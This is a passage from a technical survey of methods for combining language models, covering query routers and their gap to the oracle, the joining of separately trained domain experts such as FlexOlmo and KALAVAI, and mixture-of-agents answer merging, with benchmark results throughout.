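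The results for flagship models were more mixed. GPT-5 was the best single model at 66.0. A version of the Avengers that also weighs cost reached 68.6, and RouteLLM reached 67.7. Two other research routers did worse than GPT-5, HybridLLM at 57.6 and FrugalGPT at 59.7. The commercial service OpenRouter also did worse. Its automatic router averaged 49.7 on the nine datasets it could attempt, while GPT-5, which was in its pool, averages about 65.6 on the same nine. Routing helped more with cost, since the best router matched GPT-5's accuracy for 31.7% less money.

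The routers did worst on questions that only a few models could answer. In the small pool, 410 test questions (11.9%) had a correct answer from at most three of the 20 models. The Avengers picked one of those models 24.6% of the time and EmbedLLM 23.2%. Both did better than chance, which would be 15% at most, but they still usually missed the models that could answer.

Larger pools don't fix this. Li and colleagues found that the oracle's score rose quickly as a pool began to grow, but later models added little. Pools of the models with the highest average scores also did consistently better than random pools of the same size. So the number of downloadable models is a poor guide to how good an assembly could be, because most of them would duplicate what a few good ones already do. The quality of the embedding hardly mattered either. Replacing a 7-billion-weight embedding model with one of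 22.7 million weights lowered the Avengers' score by less than a point.

Feng and colleagues found a larger gain with a pool of 18 open-weight models, which had between 7 and 671 billion weights each. On general text tasks, the best router scored 80.6, compared with 70.3 for always using the largest model, a relative improvement of 14.6%. But the only single models they compared it with were the largest and smallest, and a mid-sized one may have been better than both. The same router did worse than the largest model when the average also included tasks involving images, video, long conversations and time series.

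### Why different routers score alike

Lu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Routing Plateau*, compared 21 routing methods on five benchmarks. The top five methods were 0.22 points apart on average, but the best configurations fell 10.6 to 29.4 points short of the oracle. Nearest-neighbour routing ranked first or second on most benchmarks and near the top on the rest.

They attribute this to routers learning mostly which models are good in general, and little about which model will get a particular question right. On hard questions, which few models answer correctly, the correct answers are spread fairly evenly across the pool, yet the routers keep choosing the models with the best overall records. Hard questions make up 8.5% to 43% of the benchmarks but account for 53% to 81% of the gap to the oracle.

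Two good routers can send as many as 70% of queries to different models and still score within about half a point of each other. Each solves questions that the other misses, in nearly equal numbers. This suggests that many of their differing choices are close to guesses.

Lu and colleagues then tested whether better training would help. They increased the training set from about 23,000 queries to 302,371, used a larger encoder and trained the router end to end instead of only its last layers. Eight routers improved by 1.24 points on average and still fell 13.3 points short of the oracle. A nearest-neighbour router did just as well with the larger training set and encoder but no end-to-end training. The researchers suspect that the query alone doesn't contain enough information, and that routers will need to see part of a model's attempt before choosing. Cascades already do this crudely, but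 FrugalGPT did worse than GPT-5 in the flagship test above, so an attempt helps only if something can judge it well.

Routing among real specialists might be easier than these benchmarks suggest. Most models in the benchmarks are general models of similar strength, so the router has to make fine distinctions between them. With one medical, one legal and one coding model, the router would mainly need to recognise the subject of each query, which routers already do well.

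### How much of the gap is real

The oracle's score is partly luck. Language models usually pick their words with some randomness, so the same model can get a question right on one try and wrong on the next. If ten identical models each have a 50% chance on every question, at least one will be right 99.9% of the time, so the oracle scores 99.9%, but no router could average better than 50%. *The Capability Frontier* (2026) relates this to the "optimizer's curse", the overestimate that results from picking the highest of several noisy measurements, and finds the problem in earlier routing benchmarks.

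In *From Sampled Outcomes to Capability Distributions*, Lai, Hu and colleagues (2026) wrote five versions of each question and had six models answer every version five times. The model that appeared best changed on 64.5% of maths questions and 97% of graduate-level science questions, depending on which answers they used. Many of these changes were probably between models that are about equally good at the question, where the choice matters little. But a router trained on single answers still learns from this noise. Lai and colleagues got generally better routers by training on averages over repeated answers, with a penalty for models whose results vary a lot.

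In *When Strong Reasoners Join the Pool* (Chen, 2026), the gap nearly disappears. With three models, one of them a strong reasoner called Nano, a perfect choice of model would have been only 1.27 points better than always using Nano. Asking Nano three times produced at least one correct answer about as often as asking all three models once, so the models' apparent complementary ability was mostly the benefit of extra tries. Lu and colleagues, however, found that about 93% of the gap between the best router and the oracle remained when they counted a model as correct only if most of its ten answers were right. Their pool had nine models, so differences between models probably matter more when no single one is far ahead. *Opportunity Is Not Realizability* (2026) distinguishes between a pool's potential gain and the gain a router can achieve in practice.

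The router that comes closest to the oracle uses no learning. Lee (2026), in *Most of the LLM Routing Gap Is Task Type*, gave 294 questions to 14 recent models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5. The questions covered seven types of task, such as maths, coding and extracting data from documents, in Korean, English and Hindi. Lee ran everything twice and counted an answer as correct only if the model got it right both times, which removes many lucky hits. The best single model answered 245 questions, and other models answered 29 of those it missed. A fixed table that assigns one model to each type of task recovers 21 of the 29, and splitting the table by language recovers two more. The table Lee adopted, which also takes cost into account, answered 262 questions for $3.33, against $7.69 for the best single model.

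These figures overstate how well the table works. Lee chose its entries using the same questions that tested it, and with 14 models to choose from, some of the winners will have been lucky. Each type of task also came from a single source, so the table may partly reflect quirks of particular benchmarks. Run-to-run variation is also large, with 5.37% of all scores flipping between two identical runs. Still, writing such a table takes no special skill or computing power, and it seems to capture much of the benefit of routing.

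### Routing to save money

The case for routing is stronger on cost than on accuracy, as Microsoft's *Switchcraft* shows. Agarwal, Namyar and colleagues built it in 2026 for tool calling, where a model has to issue exact commands to other software. If an assistant that trades shares confuses "buy" with "sell", the mistake may be impossible to undo.

Switchcraft routes tool-calling requests among eight models. Its training data came from running about 122,000 examples through all eight and comparing the function names and argument values in each command with the correct ones, without executing anything. DistilBERT, a small language model with 66 million weights, was trained on these results to predict which models would succeed. Switchcraft sends each request to the cheapest model with at least a 50% predicted chance of success, or to the model with the highest chance if none reaches 50%.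 It compares models by what they actually cost to run on the training queries, because a model with a low price per word can still be expensive if it writes a lot. Routing adds 3 to 17 milliseconds.

Switchcraft reached 82.9% accuracy, compared with 82.3% for GPT-5.3-chat, the best single model, and 89.4% for the oracle. It cost 84% less than GPT-5.3-chat. The 82.9% comes from the best of 20 training runs, and the average run scored 81.9%, slightly below GPT-5.3-chat. The router closes about 9% of the gap between the best single model and the oracle. Agarwal and colleagues report 37% because they measure from the cheapest model.

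In 7.4% of cases on a separate validation set, the router picked a model that failed when another would have succeeded. In a further 9.7%, every model failed, so a better router would not have helped.

The two open-weight models in the pool scored lowest, Qwen-3.5-9B with 72.4% and Kimi-K2.5 with 60.9%. They often wrapped commands in extra text, invented argument values or replied in prose instead of calling the tool. Two models are a small sample, but a system limited to open models would need better tool callers than these for routing to match GPT-5.3-chat.

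## Joining domain experts that were trained separately

A router that picks one model per query leaves the whole answer to that model. Other methods join the experts more closely, so that several can contribute to one answer, and the choice of expert can change with every token (a word or piece of a word). Some of these methods fuse the experts into one network, while others keep the models separate and switch between them mid-answer. A few work even when the experts' owners never share their training data. But in all the main experiments, the experts began as copies or close relatives of one general model, and a strict tier would keep that general model closed.

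### Early methods

Most language models are transformers, which are stacks of layers that each have two main parts. Attention lets each token draw information from the tokens before it, and the feedforward part then processes each token separately. Researchers who join experts usually assume that attention works much the same way in every field and that the feedforward parts hold most of the specialised knowledge.

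In *Branch-Train-Merge*, Li, Gururangan and colleagues (2022) trained a seed model on mixed text, copied it, and trained each copy further as an expert on one kind of text, such as legal or scientific documents. The copies never communicated during training. To write the next token, the method averages the experts' predictions, giving more weight to those that predict the current kind of text well. With 64 experts, it performed as well as a single model trained with 2.5 times the computation. Experts trained on random shares of the data did worse, so specialisation helped. Removing an expert also removes its data's influence on the answers, provided the seed model never saw that data.

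In *Branch-Train-MiX*, Sukhbaatar, Golovneva and colleagues (2024) trained three copies of Llama 2 (7 billion weights), one each on maths, code and Wikipedia. They then merged the copies into a mixture-of-experts, a single network that activates only some of its modules, called experts, for each token. To do this, they placed the copies' feedforward parts side by side in each layer as the experts, added a small router to choose between them, and averaged all the other weights.

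The specialists had lost much of their general knowledge. On a trivia test the original Llama scored 58.5, the maths copy 37.1 and the code copy 29.9, so the researchers kept the original's feedforward parts as a fourth expert. Because the parts had never been trained together, the joined network needed another 80 billion tokens of training on all four experts' data. Hospitals or companies that cannot pool their data cannot do this final training.

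### FlexOlmo

Shi, Bhagia and colleagues (2025), in *FLEXOLMO*, found a way to do without it. They trained a public model with 7 billion weights on a trillion tokens of web text. Each data owner receives this model and adds a second feedforward module, initially a copy of the public one, to every layer. The owner trains the new module on private data and freezes everything else, including the attention parts and the public module. Because every expert is trained alongside the same public module, the experts are compatible even though they were not trained together. Training an expert took 50 billion tokens, a twentieth of the public model's total.

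In the joined network, the feedforward part of each layer computes

*y* = Σ softmax(*rᵢ* · *x*) *Mᵢ*(*x*)

Here *x* is the layer's internal representation of a token, a list of 4,096 numbers, and *Mᵢ*(*x*) is the output of expert *i* for that token. Each expert has its own router list *rᵢ* of the same length. Multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the results gives the expert's score, *rᵢ* · *x*. The sum covers only the highest-scoring experts, four in the final model. Softmax turns the scores into weights that grow exponentially with the score, so if the maths expert scores 3 and the public module scores 2, the maths expert counts about 2.7 times as much. The network repeats this for every token in every layer, so a single sentence can use several experts.

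An ordinary mixture-of-experts learns its router from all the data at once. In FlexOlmo, each owner instead starts the expert's router list from the average embedding of some private documents and adjusts it while training the expert. An operator joins the experts by stacking these lists, which requires no further training. However, each list was trained only against the public module, not the other experts. To compensate, Shi and colleagues lower each expert's score by a constant, so it must exceed the public module's score by a margin. They can also tune the router on public documents that resemble the private ones.

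Shi and colleagues simulated the data owners. They first joined the public model with three experts and compared the result with several alternatives. An "expert alone" is a full copy of the public model trained further on one data set.

| Model | Average of eight test groups | Maths | Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public model | 36.9 | 8.1 | 1.0 |
| Maths expert alone | 42.5 | 50.4 | 18.1 |
| Code expert alone | 27.5 | 6.0 | 22.4 |
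| Educational-text expert alone | 37.2 | 13.1 | 4.3 |
| One expert per query, chosen by a language model | 40.8 | 41.5 | 20.7 |
| Branch-Train-Merge | 43.4 | 21.2 | 22.3 |
| FlexOlmo | 47.8 | 50.7 | 17.3 |
| Joint training, same computation, half the data | 46.3 | 49.4 | 22.2 |
| Joint training, double the computation, all the data | 51.5 | 53.4 | 27.0 |

FlexOlmo outperformed every expert alone and slightly outperformed joint training on the same computing budget. Joint training on all the data scored 3.7 points higher than FlexOlmo, which is roughly how much performance was lost by keeping the data separate. The code expert's score on code also fell by almost a quarter after joining.

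Choosing one expert per query scored only 40.8 because the classifier was poor. Choosing the best of the public model and the three experts for each of the eight test groups would average 46.4. FlexOlmo scores 47.8, so mixing experts inside the network does slightly better than even ideal routing by subject.

Training the experts alongside a shared, frozen public module matters more. When Shi and colleagues trained them without it, the joined model's average score fell from 46.7 to 38.8 and its maths score from 51.5 to 19.3. Neither version used router tuning.

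The full version has seven experts, for news, creative writing, code, academic papers, educational text, maths and Reddit posts. It averaged 52.4 on a wider set of tests, compared with 42.4 for the public model and 47.6 for Branch-Train-Merge. All seven experts scored below the public model when used alone. Removing the news expert made the model worse at writing news and hardly affected anything else.

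Sharing an expert's weights instead of its training data still leaks a little of that data. Given the first 32 tokens of each of 10,000 documents from the maths collection, the maths expert reproduced the continuation almost exactly for 1.6% of them, compared with 0.7% for the joined model and 0.1% for a model not trained on the collection.

### Joining experts after pretraining

FlexOlmo joins models at the pretraining stage, when they learn to predict text. In *Train Separately, Merge Together*, Morrison, Adhikesaven and colleagues (2026) extended the method to post-training, the later stage that teaches models to follow instructions and solve problems. They started from a finished chat model with 7 billion weights and trained four experts for it, in maths, code, tool use and safety (refusing harmful requests without refusing harmless ones).

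Freezing everything except the new modules no longer worked. Tool use, for example, relies on new special tokens, which the frozen parts of the network could not learn. The tool-use expert scored 20.3 with those parts frozen and 46.4 when they were trained too. So the researchers gradually unfroze the shared parts, averaged the differing versions when they joined the experts, and then trained only the router. Training the router required 5% of the fine-tuning examples from every field, so unlike FlexOlmo, this method requires data owners to share some data.

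The joined model averaged 49.1 over seven categories, up from 31.3 for the chat model. Redoing the post-training on all the data together gave 47.8. Fully retraining from an earlier stage gave 50.5, but requires the original pretraining checkpoint and all the data. Full retraining scored 59.6 on code, compared with 49.9 for the joined model, and the joined model's chat score fell from 48.9 to 38.7. The modules are easy to replace. Swapping an old code expert for a better one raised the code score from 33.4 to 49.9 and changed no other category's score by more than two points.

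In this design, safety was one expert module among several. The joined model's safety score rose from 74.9 to 94.0 when the researchers added the safety expert, while its maths, code and tool-use scores barely changed. If a developer published such a model openly, anyone could leave out the safety expert and keep the rest.

Morrison and colleagues also found that training an expert only on its own field seriously harms its chat performance. A maths expert fine-tuned only on maths examples scored 15.7 on chat, and mixing in general examples raised that to 40.9. The experts that joined well had therefore all been trained on general conversation too.

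The simplest way to join models is to average their weights, but this usually fails once training has moved the experts' weights far apart. Morrison and colleagues got an almost useless model this way, with an average score of 6.5. In *Mixture-Trained Merging for Unified Multi-Objective Models*, Kim, Jang and colleagues (2026) averaged a maths expert and a code expert tuned from the same Qwen model. As the code expert's share rose, the maths score dropped from about 85 to below 50, and no ratio preserved both skills. They explain that training moves each expert to a different region of possible weights, and the points in between are not good models. When each expert trained on a mixture of 70% its own field and 30% the other, averages over a wide range of ratios worked well, but this requires each party to have data from the other's field.

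Distilling the experts into a new model avoids the problem. *Open-MOPD* (Gao, Chi and colleagues, 2026) distilled three experts, for maths, code and instruction following, into one student with 3 billion weights. The first attempt averaged only 28.05, partly because instruction-following answers are short, so that domain supplied 20% of the prompts but only 1% of the tokens that the student learned from. After the researchers rebalanced the training, the student reached 31.24, close to the 31.55 of three separate students with perfect routing between them. The combined student takes little compute to run because it is a single small model. The three experts and the student all started from the same general fine-tuned model.

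### When joining pays

In *KALAVAI*, Kumaresan (2026) tried to predict the benefit of joining specialist models before anyone trains a router. In the experiments, each contributor continues training a copy of the same checkpoint (a saved state of a partly trained model) on one field. The checkpoint usually comes from Pythia, a family of small open models. The joined system runs all the specialists on every token, and a small router, trained briefly on mixed data, weights their predictions.

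Kumaresan measures quality by loss, a penalty that grows when a model gives the correct next token a low probability. A specialist's divergence is the percentage by which it reduces the base model's loss in its own field. The gain from joining is the percentage by which the joined system reduces the loss of the best single specialist, averaged over all the fields. Across six experiments, the two were related by

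gain ≈ 0.82 × divergence − 2.72

An average divergence of 10% thus predicts a gain of about 5.5%, and joining isn't worthwhile when the divergence is below about 3.3%. The formula is only a rough guide, because it was fitted to six data points and its slope could be anywhere between 0.35 and 1.28. In a later test with 20 specialists, it predicted a gain of 10%, but the actual gain was 16.7%.

The losses for the smallest model show where the gain comes from (lower is better):

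| Model | Code | Science | Fiction | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 2.087 | 2.892 | 2.974 | 2.651 |
| Code specialist | 1.879 | 2.909 | 2.977 | 2.588 |
| Science specialist | 2.174 | 2.557 | 3.061 | 2.597 |
| Fiction specialist | 2.102 | 2.890 | 2.219 | 2.404 |
| One model trained on all three fields | 1.964 | 2.639 | 2.083 | 2.229 |
| Joined system | 1.879 | 2.557 | 2.219 | 2.218 |

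Outside their fields, the specialists were mostly a little worse than the base model. The science specialist lost the most, about 4% on code and 3% on fiction. The router sent nearly every token to the right specialist, so the joined system matched the best specialist in each field. When all three specialists were weighted equally instead, the system did 1.19% worse than the best specialist, because two of the three were always working outside their field.

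Adding specialists increased the gain because they covered more of the test's five fields. Two specialists gave a gain of 1.76%, three gave 4.39%, four gave 11.39% and five gave 12.95%.

Joining is mostly useful when the owners can't pool their data. One model trained on all three fields with the same total computation performed nearly the same as the joined system. A larger one, with about as many weights as the three specialists together, beat the best specialist by 10.87%, compared with 7.72% for the joined system.

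The gains may also be smaller when the starting model is more fully trained. Most of the experiments began from a checkpoint only 7% of the way through pretraining. For the model with a billion weights, the gain was 8.75% from an early checkpoint but 0.40% from the fully trained model, although the smallest model gained about as much at every stage. Lower loss did not clearly improve answers. The joined billion-weight system averaged 49.6% on standard benchmarks and its base model 50.6%, a difference within the noise. Running three specialists took about three times as long as running one, and running only the router's preferred specialist made the smallest system worse than its base model.

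### Switching between separate models

Xiong, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Token-Level LLM Collaboration via FUSIONROUTE*, keep the experts as separate models and choose between them at every token. Their router is a language model that picks an expert and also predicts the next token itself. The system then multiplies the expert's probabilities by the router's. If the expert gives "7" a probability of 50% and "8" a probability of 40%, while the router gives them 20% and 60%, the products are 0.10 and 0.24, so the system writes "8".

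The router contributes its own prediction because choosing among experts has limits. If every expert is wrong about a token, no choice can fix it. Xiong and colleagues also prove that no routing rule learned only from ideal answers can guarantee a nearly ideal answer, even when some sequence of choices would produce one. The router learns how good each next token would be if the rest of the answer were ideal too, but the experts have to write the rest, and they may be unable to continue well from the token that looked best.

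With three Llama models of 8 billion weights each, FusionRoute averaged 56.6% on five tests of maths, code and instruction following. The maths expert averaged 42.6%, the code expert 43.0% and the instruction expert 51.2%. The instruction expert is Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, a general chat model, and the router started as a copy of it. Given the same training but no experts to call, that model reached 53.6%. The extra training therefore accounts for almost half of FusionRoute's improvement over the instruction expert, and the specialists for the other three points. On school maths, FusionRoute scored 82% and the maths expert alone 86%.

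In *Learning to Select, Not Relearn*, Molavi, Su and colleagues (2026) switch between LoRA adapters rather than whole models. LoRA adapters are small sets of added weights, and were also used to make the German-law models. One general Llama model stays frozen, and five adapters specialise it for school maths, science questions, medical exams, reading comprehension and grammar. The researchers trained each adapter separately, using reinforcement learning on questions with checkable answers, then froze it.

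Earlier methods blended the adapters in proportions set by a router. Molavi and colleagues object that each adapter learns to correct the general model at full strength, so a weight of 0.7 applies only 70% of the correction it learned. Their router picks one adapter for each token and applies it in full. Picking one adapter gives no smooth signal for training, so they adjust the router as if it had blended them. The router needed at most 1,000 examples per task.

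On Llama with 3 billion weights, this hard routing averaged 72.07 over the five tasks. LoRAMixer, a blending method that also retrains the adapters, scored 65.67 or 70.81 depending on its settings. A small classifier that read the prompt and chose one adapter for the whole answer scored 72.79, slightly higher than hard routing, and recognised the task 99.7% of the time. There is little reason to switch adapters during the answer when a prompt belongs to one field.

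The researchers then put a school maths problem from the GSM8K test and a yes-or-no reading question from BoolQ in each prompt. None of the systems had been trained on such prompts.

| Routing | Maths question | Reading question | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| One adapter for the whole prompt | 61.61 | 63.88 | 62.75 |
| One adapter per token | 59.04 | 73.00 | 66.02 |

Switching helped on the reading question and slightly hurt on the maths. The format probably lowered both methods' scores, since hard routing on the 3-billion-weight model had scored 73.62 and 83.09 when the same kinds of question were asked separately. The two questions were also unrelated, so a controller could have split the prompt and sent each half to the right adapter. The test does not cover harder problems, in which one field's answer depends on another's.

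### What is left without a common base

The methods differ in how much data the joining step needs, but they all depend on a shared general model:

| Method | Common starting point | General part in the joined system | Data for joining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Branch-Train-Merge | Seed model trained on mixed text | Each expert is a full copy | Small sample of text |
| Branch-Train-MiX | Llama 2 | Original model as a fourth expert | 80 billion tokens from all fields |
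| FlexOlmo | Public web-text model | Frozen attention and public module | None, or a little public text |
| Morrison and colleagues' method | Finished chat model | Frozen copy of its feedforward parts | 5% of the fine-tuning examples |
| KALAVAI | One saved checkpoint | Each specialist is a full copy | Small mixed sample |
| FusionRoute | Models from one family | The router | About 400,000 mixed examples |
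| Hard-routed adapters | Llama 3 chat model | The whole frozen model | Up to 1,000 examples per task |

The newer *Training-Free Dynamic Upcycling of Expert Language Models* (2026) joins experts much as Branch-Train-MiX does but without retraining them together, and it still requires them to share an architecture. *EMO* (2026) doesn't need anyone to sort the training data into fields. Its router picks experts for all the tokens in a document from the same small group, and the groups develop specialities during training. But they form within one broad model, so the method doesn't join experts that separate parties have trained.

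If developers could not release the base model, adapters and FlexOlmo's modules would be useless on their own, because they correct or replace parts of the network and cannot generate text without the rest of it. The experts from Branch-Train-Merge, Branch-Train-MiX and KALAVAI can run alone, but each contains a modified copy of the base model, so releasing an expert also releases the base in altered form.

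Such copies vary widely in how much general ability they keep. After correction for guessing, FlexOlmo's stand-alone code expert kept 15% of the public model's MMLU score, the news expert 37% and the maths expert 83%. The tuned medical and legal models kept 87% to 99% of their base models' scores. Long training on code alone can produce a fairly narrow model, though the lost skills may return quickly with more training, as they did after unlearning in Rathi and Radford's experiment. A regulator could reasonably classify the code expert as narrow and the joined model as general.

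The base model does not need to be good at the experts' subjects. Joining experts to FlexOlmo's public model raised its score from 8.1 to 50.7 on maths and from 1.0 to 17.3 on code. If a rule kept only strong general models closed, weak ones would still be available as bases, and separate parties could add the missing fields. FlexOlmo is the best evidence that this works, but its base was trained on a trillion tokens of general text. None of these experiments shows how little general training would be enough.

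Anyone could also keep building experts for the already public Llama, Qwen or OLMo models. But moving those experts to a better base model would be expensive. Morrison and colleagues point out that upgrading their general model means retraining every expert.

Experts with unrelated origins are harder to join. Kumaresan tested a mild version of this problem by starting the specialists from checkpoints at different stages of the same model's training. The joined system remained useful and was only about one percentage point worse, but the router became less certain and gave the code specialist 11% of the weight on fiction. Models from different developers differ far more than these checkpoints do. Their layers may differ in size, so an operator can't place their modules side by side. They may also split text into different tokens, so a system can't multiply their predictions as FusionRoute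 does.

The models that best fit a strict tier are even harder to join. A protein-structure predictor doesn't produce next-word predictions that could be blended with a language model's, and its layers don't correspond to a language model's layers, so an assembly can use it only as an outside tool.

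## Merging the answers of several models

Language models from different developers usually can't share layers or pool their predictions, but they can all read and write text. A system can therefore put the same question to several of them and have an aggregator model combine their answers into one. This needs no training and no access to the models' weights. It takes several times as much computing as a single answer, and much of the benefit may come from having several answers, even if they all come from the same model.

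### Mixture-of-agents

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Mixture-of-Agents Enhances Large Language Model Capabilities*, arranged six open models in three layers:

1. Each of the six models receives the user's question and answers it independently.
2. The same six models receive the question again, together with all six answers, and each writes a new answer.
3. One model, the aggregator, receives the question and the six new answers and writes the reply that the user sees.

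In the second and third layers, the models receive instructions that some of the answers may be wrong or biased and that they should write a better answer instead of copying one. The models that supply answers are called proposers.

The system makes 6 + 6 + 1 = 13 model calls. With *n* proposers and *l* layers, the number is *n*(*l* − 1) + 1, so a two-layer version with six proposers makes seven. The last seven of the 13 calls are also longer, because each reads six earlier answers. If each answer is 500 tokens long, the system writes 6,500 tokens and reads 21,000 tokens of earlier answers to produce one reply. The user sees nothing until the last layer starts.

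A merged answer can be better than any of the proposals. For a question about how to become an author, the judge model gave the best of the six proposals a 16% chance of being preferred to a reference answer, and gave the merged answer a 33% chance.

The choice of aggregator strongly affects the quality of the merged answer. Wang and colleagues gave the same six proposers to different aggregators in a two-layer system, and the score on their main benchmark ranged from 41.5% to 61.3%. WizardLM scored 51.3% alone, the highest of the six models, and only 52.9% as aggregator.

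### What the win over GPT-4o measured

In 2024 a three-layer system made entirely of open models scored 65.1% on AlpacaEval 2.0, compared with 57.5% for GPT-4o, then the leading closed model on that benchmark.

AlpacaEval consists of 805 instructions of the kind people give to chat assistants. A judge model based on GPT-4 compares each answer with one from an older GPT-4 model and estimates the chance that the tested model's answer is better. The score is the average of these chances, corrected for the judge's bias toward long answers. The benchmark does not separately check whether the answers are true.

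The judge ranks models in almost the same order as human raters do, but its own preferences can still decide a close comparison. Two versions of Gemma 2 with only 9 billion weights, tuned to give preferred answers, later scored 76.7% and 72.4%, far above GPT-4o. The length correction can also reverse a ranking. *Attention-MoA* (Wen, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports that Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 83.0% and Claude Sonnet 4.5 61.7% before the correction, but 65.7% and 73.5% after it. Merging tends to produce thorough, well-organised answers, which such a judge may score highly for reasons other than accuracy.

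The gains were smaller on problems with checkable answers. On MATH, a set of competition math problems, the best single model solved 54.4% and the best merged system solved 58.4%. On AlpacaEval, the three-layer system had beaten its best member by almost 14 points. Wang and colleagues did not compare the MATH results with a closed model.

### Sampling one model repeatedly

The main objection to mixture-of-agents is that the proposers may not need to be different models. Li, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Mixture-of-Agents*, kept the two-layer design but took all six proposals from WizardLM, whose answers vary from one try to the next. This version, Self-MoA, scored 65.7% on AlpacaEval, compared with 59.1% for the two-layer mixture. It also scored slightly higher than the three-layer mixture (65.4%), with seven calls instead of 13.

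The margin depends on whose measurement of the mixture is right, since Wang and colleagues reported 61.3% for what appears to be the same two-layer system. They also found that mixing beat repeated sampling, which scored 56.7%. But a table elsewhere in their paper gives the same 56.7% for Qwen1.5-110B as the only proposer, and 63.8% for WizardLM. Their own results therefore already showed that repeated answers from the best proposer could beat the mixture.

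Li and colleagues then tested a pool of specialists, which is closer to an assembly of narrow models. The pool contained a general Qwen model, a coding model and a maths model, each clearly ahead on one of three tests. The researchers tried 13 mixtures of six proposals, with the general model as aggregator.

| System | General knowledge | Code reasoning | Competition maths | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
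| General model alone | 66.2 | 36.3 | 53.8 | 52.1 |
| Coding model alone | 60.9 | 49.5 | 53.8 | 54.7 |
| Maths model alone | 54.4 | 27.9 | 69.6 | 50.6 |
| Two proposals from each model | 67.9 | 42.9 | 64.4 | 58.4 |
| Best mixture (three maths, three coding) | 65.8 | 47.0 | 67.3 | 60.0 |
| Six proposals from the coding model | 65.2 | 50.8 | 63.1 | 59.7 |
| Six proposals from the best model for each test | 69.0 | 50.8 | 68.4 | 62.7 |
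| The same, with that model also as aggregator | 69.0 | 52.6 | 69.8 | 63.8 |

The last two systems performed best, but they need to know which test a question comes from. In effect, they route each question to a model and then sample it repeatedly, much like the Avengers. Sending each question once to the right model would average 61.7, which is better than the best mixture and takes a seventh of the calls. When the subject is easy to recognise, as it is here, consulting specialists in other subjects mostly adds worse answers.

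The maths column also shows that a weak aggregator can lower the score. The maths model scored 69.6 alone but 68.4 when the general model merged several of its answers.

### Quality against diversity

A second opinion is useful if it is often right and its mistakes are different. Suppose a strong model answers 70% of questions correctly and always gives the same answer, so asking it again adds nothing. Two helpers each have accuracy *q* and make independent mistakes. If the system counts as right whenever at least two of the three answers are right, its accuracy is

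1.4*q* − 0.4*q*²

| Accuracy of each helper | Accuracy of the three together |
|---|---|
| 70% | 78.4% |
| 60% | 69.6% |
| 50% | 60.0% |

Helpers as good as the strong model add more than eight points. Helpers ten points weaker add nothing, and helpers twenty points weaker lower the score by ten points, even though their mistakes are completely independent.

Real mixtures are less attractive than this for two reasons. First, the strong model's answers vary, so sampling it several times also helps. If that alone raised its accuracy to 73%, the helpers would need to be about 64% accurate to match it. Second, different models make many of the same mistakes. Turkmen, Buyukates and Bastopcu (2026), in *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model*, show mathematically that shared mistakes set a minimum error rate that adding more models can't reduce. They choose models by how much new information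 each one adds to those already chosen, and this beat other selection methods on three datasets at the same number of calls. *Mixture of Complementary Agents for Robust LLM Ensemble* (2026) likewise argues that how well the whole group fits together matters more than each model's quality or how much any two models differ.

Li and colleagues measured the trade-off between the quality and diversity of proposals. For each of the three tests, they built more than 70 sets of proposals and recorded the proposers' average accuracy and the diversity of their answers. They then used a statistical fit to estimate how much each contributed to the accuracy of the merged answer. Raising quality by one standard deviation, a typical amount of variation between the sets, added 2.6 points in general knowledge, 4.5 in code and 4.7 in maths. Raising diversity by one standard deviation added 1.8, 1.4 and 2.8.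 Both help, but adding weaker models to increase diversity usually lowers accuracy overall.

### When mixing still won

Mixing helped most when the models were about equally good. Li and colleagues first merged 30 answers from a Qwen model on general-knowledge questions. Adding a Llama model of about equal ability raised accuracy by around two points, while adding the coding model, which was five points weaker, lowered it by more than 1.5 points. Mixing models of about equal ability did not always help, though. In a smaller version of the test with six answers, using three each from Qwen and Llama scored 70.7, and using all six from Llama scored 71.3.

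Mixing also did slightly better when the type of question wasn't known in advance. Two of the 13 specialist mixtures beat six proposals from the coding model, which was the best single model on average, by 0.17 and 0.35 points. These margins would matter only if it were difficult to route questions to the right model.

Later papers report more favorable results for mixing models. In *Understanding Agent Scaling in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems via Diversity* (2026), a mixture of models beat the best single model on formal logic problems with the same number of agents, even when the copies of the single model had different prompts. *Mixture-of-Models* (2026) found that copies of one model improved on majority voting, but their gains from further rounds faded sooner than a mixed group's. *Multi-Agent Relay Thinking* (2026) reports 72.4% accuracy on questions about images for three different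 open models, against 70.2% for the best of them playing three roles. The test had 500 questions, so the difference is 11 answers and could be due to chance.

The clearest comparison using recent models comes from OpenRouter, which sells access to many companies' models. Its Fusion service sends a question to several models, has a judge model list where their answers agree, contradict each other or leave gaps, and then writes one answer. In *Surpassing Frontier Performance with Fusion*, Thomas tested it on DRACO, a set of 100 research tasks. A model grades each task against about 39 criteria. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 58.8% alone, 65.5% when Fusion merged two of its own answers, and 67.6% when one of the two came from GPT-5.5. Merging two answers from the same model therefore added 6.7 points, and using a second company's model for one of them added another 2.1.

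### Choosing an answer or writing a new one

An assembly can also return one of the proposals unchanged. *Best-of-∞* (2025) describes choosing it by vote, with a model trained to score answers, or with a language model as judge. For programs, *Wisdom and Delusion of LLM Ensembles for Code Generation and Repair* (2025) tests rules that use the models' confidence or the similarity of their outputs. The result can't be better than the best proposal, but returning a proposal unchanged avoids the errors that rewriting it could introduce.

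Writing a new answer works better than picking one of the proposals on open-ended requests. When Wang and colleagues had the aggregator pick the best proposal instead of writing its own answer, AlpacaEval scores fell substantially. Li and colleagues had the aggregator pick the most consistent proposal and got 60.2% with WizardLM's answers, compared with 65.7% for a merged answer.

*Agentic Aggregation for Parallel Scaling of Long-Horizon Agentic Tasks* (2026) found the same on long research tasks, where each attempt contains good material and choosing one discards the good material in the others. Picking one attempt came much closer to merging on search questions, where an attempt is usually clearly right or wrong. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions with definite answers, *PoTRE* (2026) scored 39.8% by merging answers from Gemini 3 Flash and 38.1% by taking a majority vote.

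Picking the best answer works especially well for programs, since the system can run them and compare results. *Diversity over Scale* (2026) had five open models, each with 8 to 12 billion weights, write programs for machine-learning competitions over several rounds. The final programs were 16.7% better than those of Llama 3.3 with 70 billion weights, and came within 7.1% of those from a Qwen model with 122 billion. But they were only 5.8% better than those of the best of the five working alone, a difference that could easily be chance. The practical advantage of using all five was that nobody had to know in advance which one was best.

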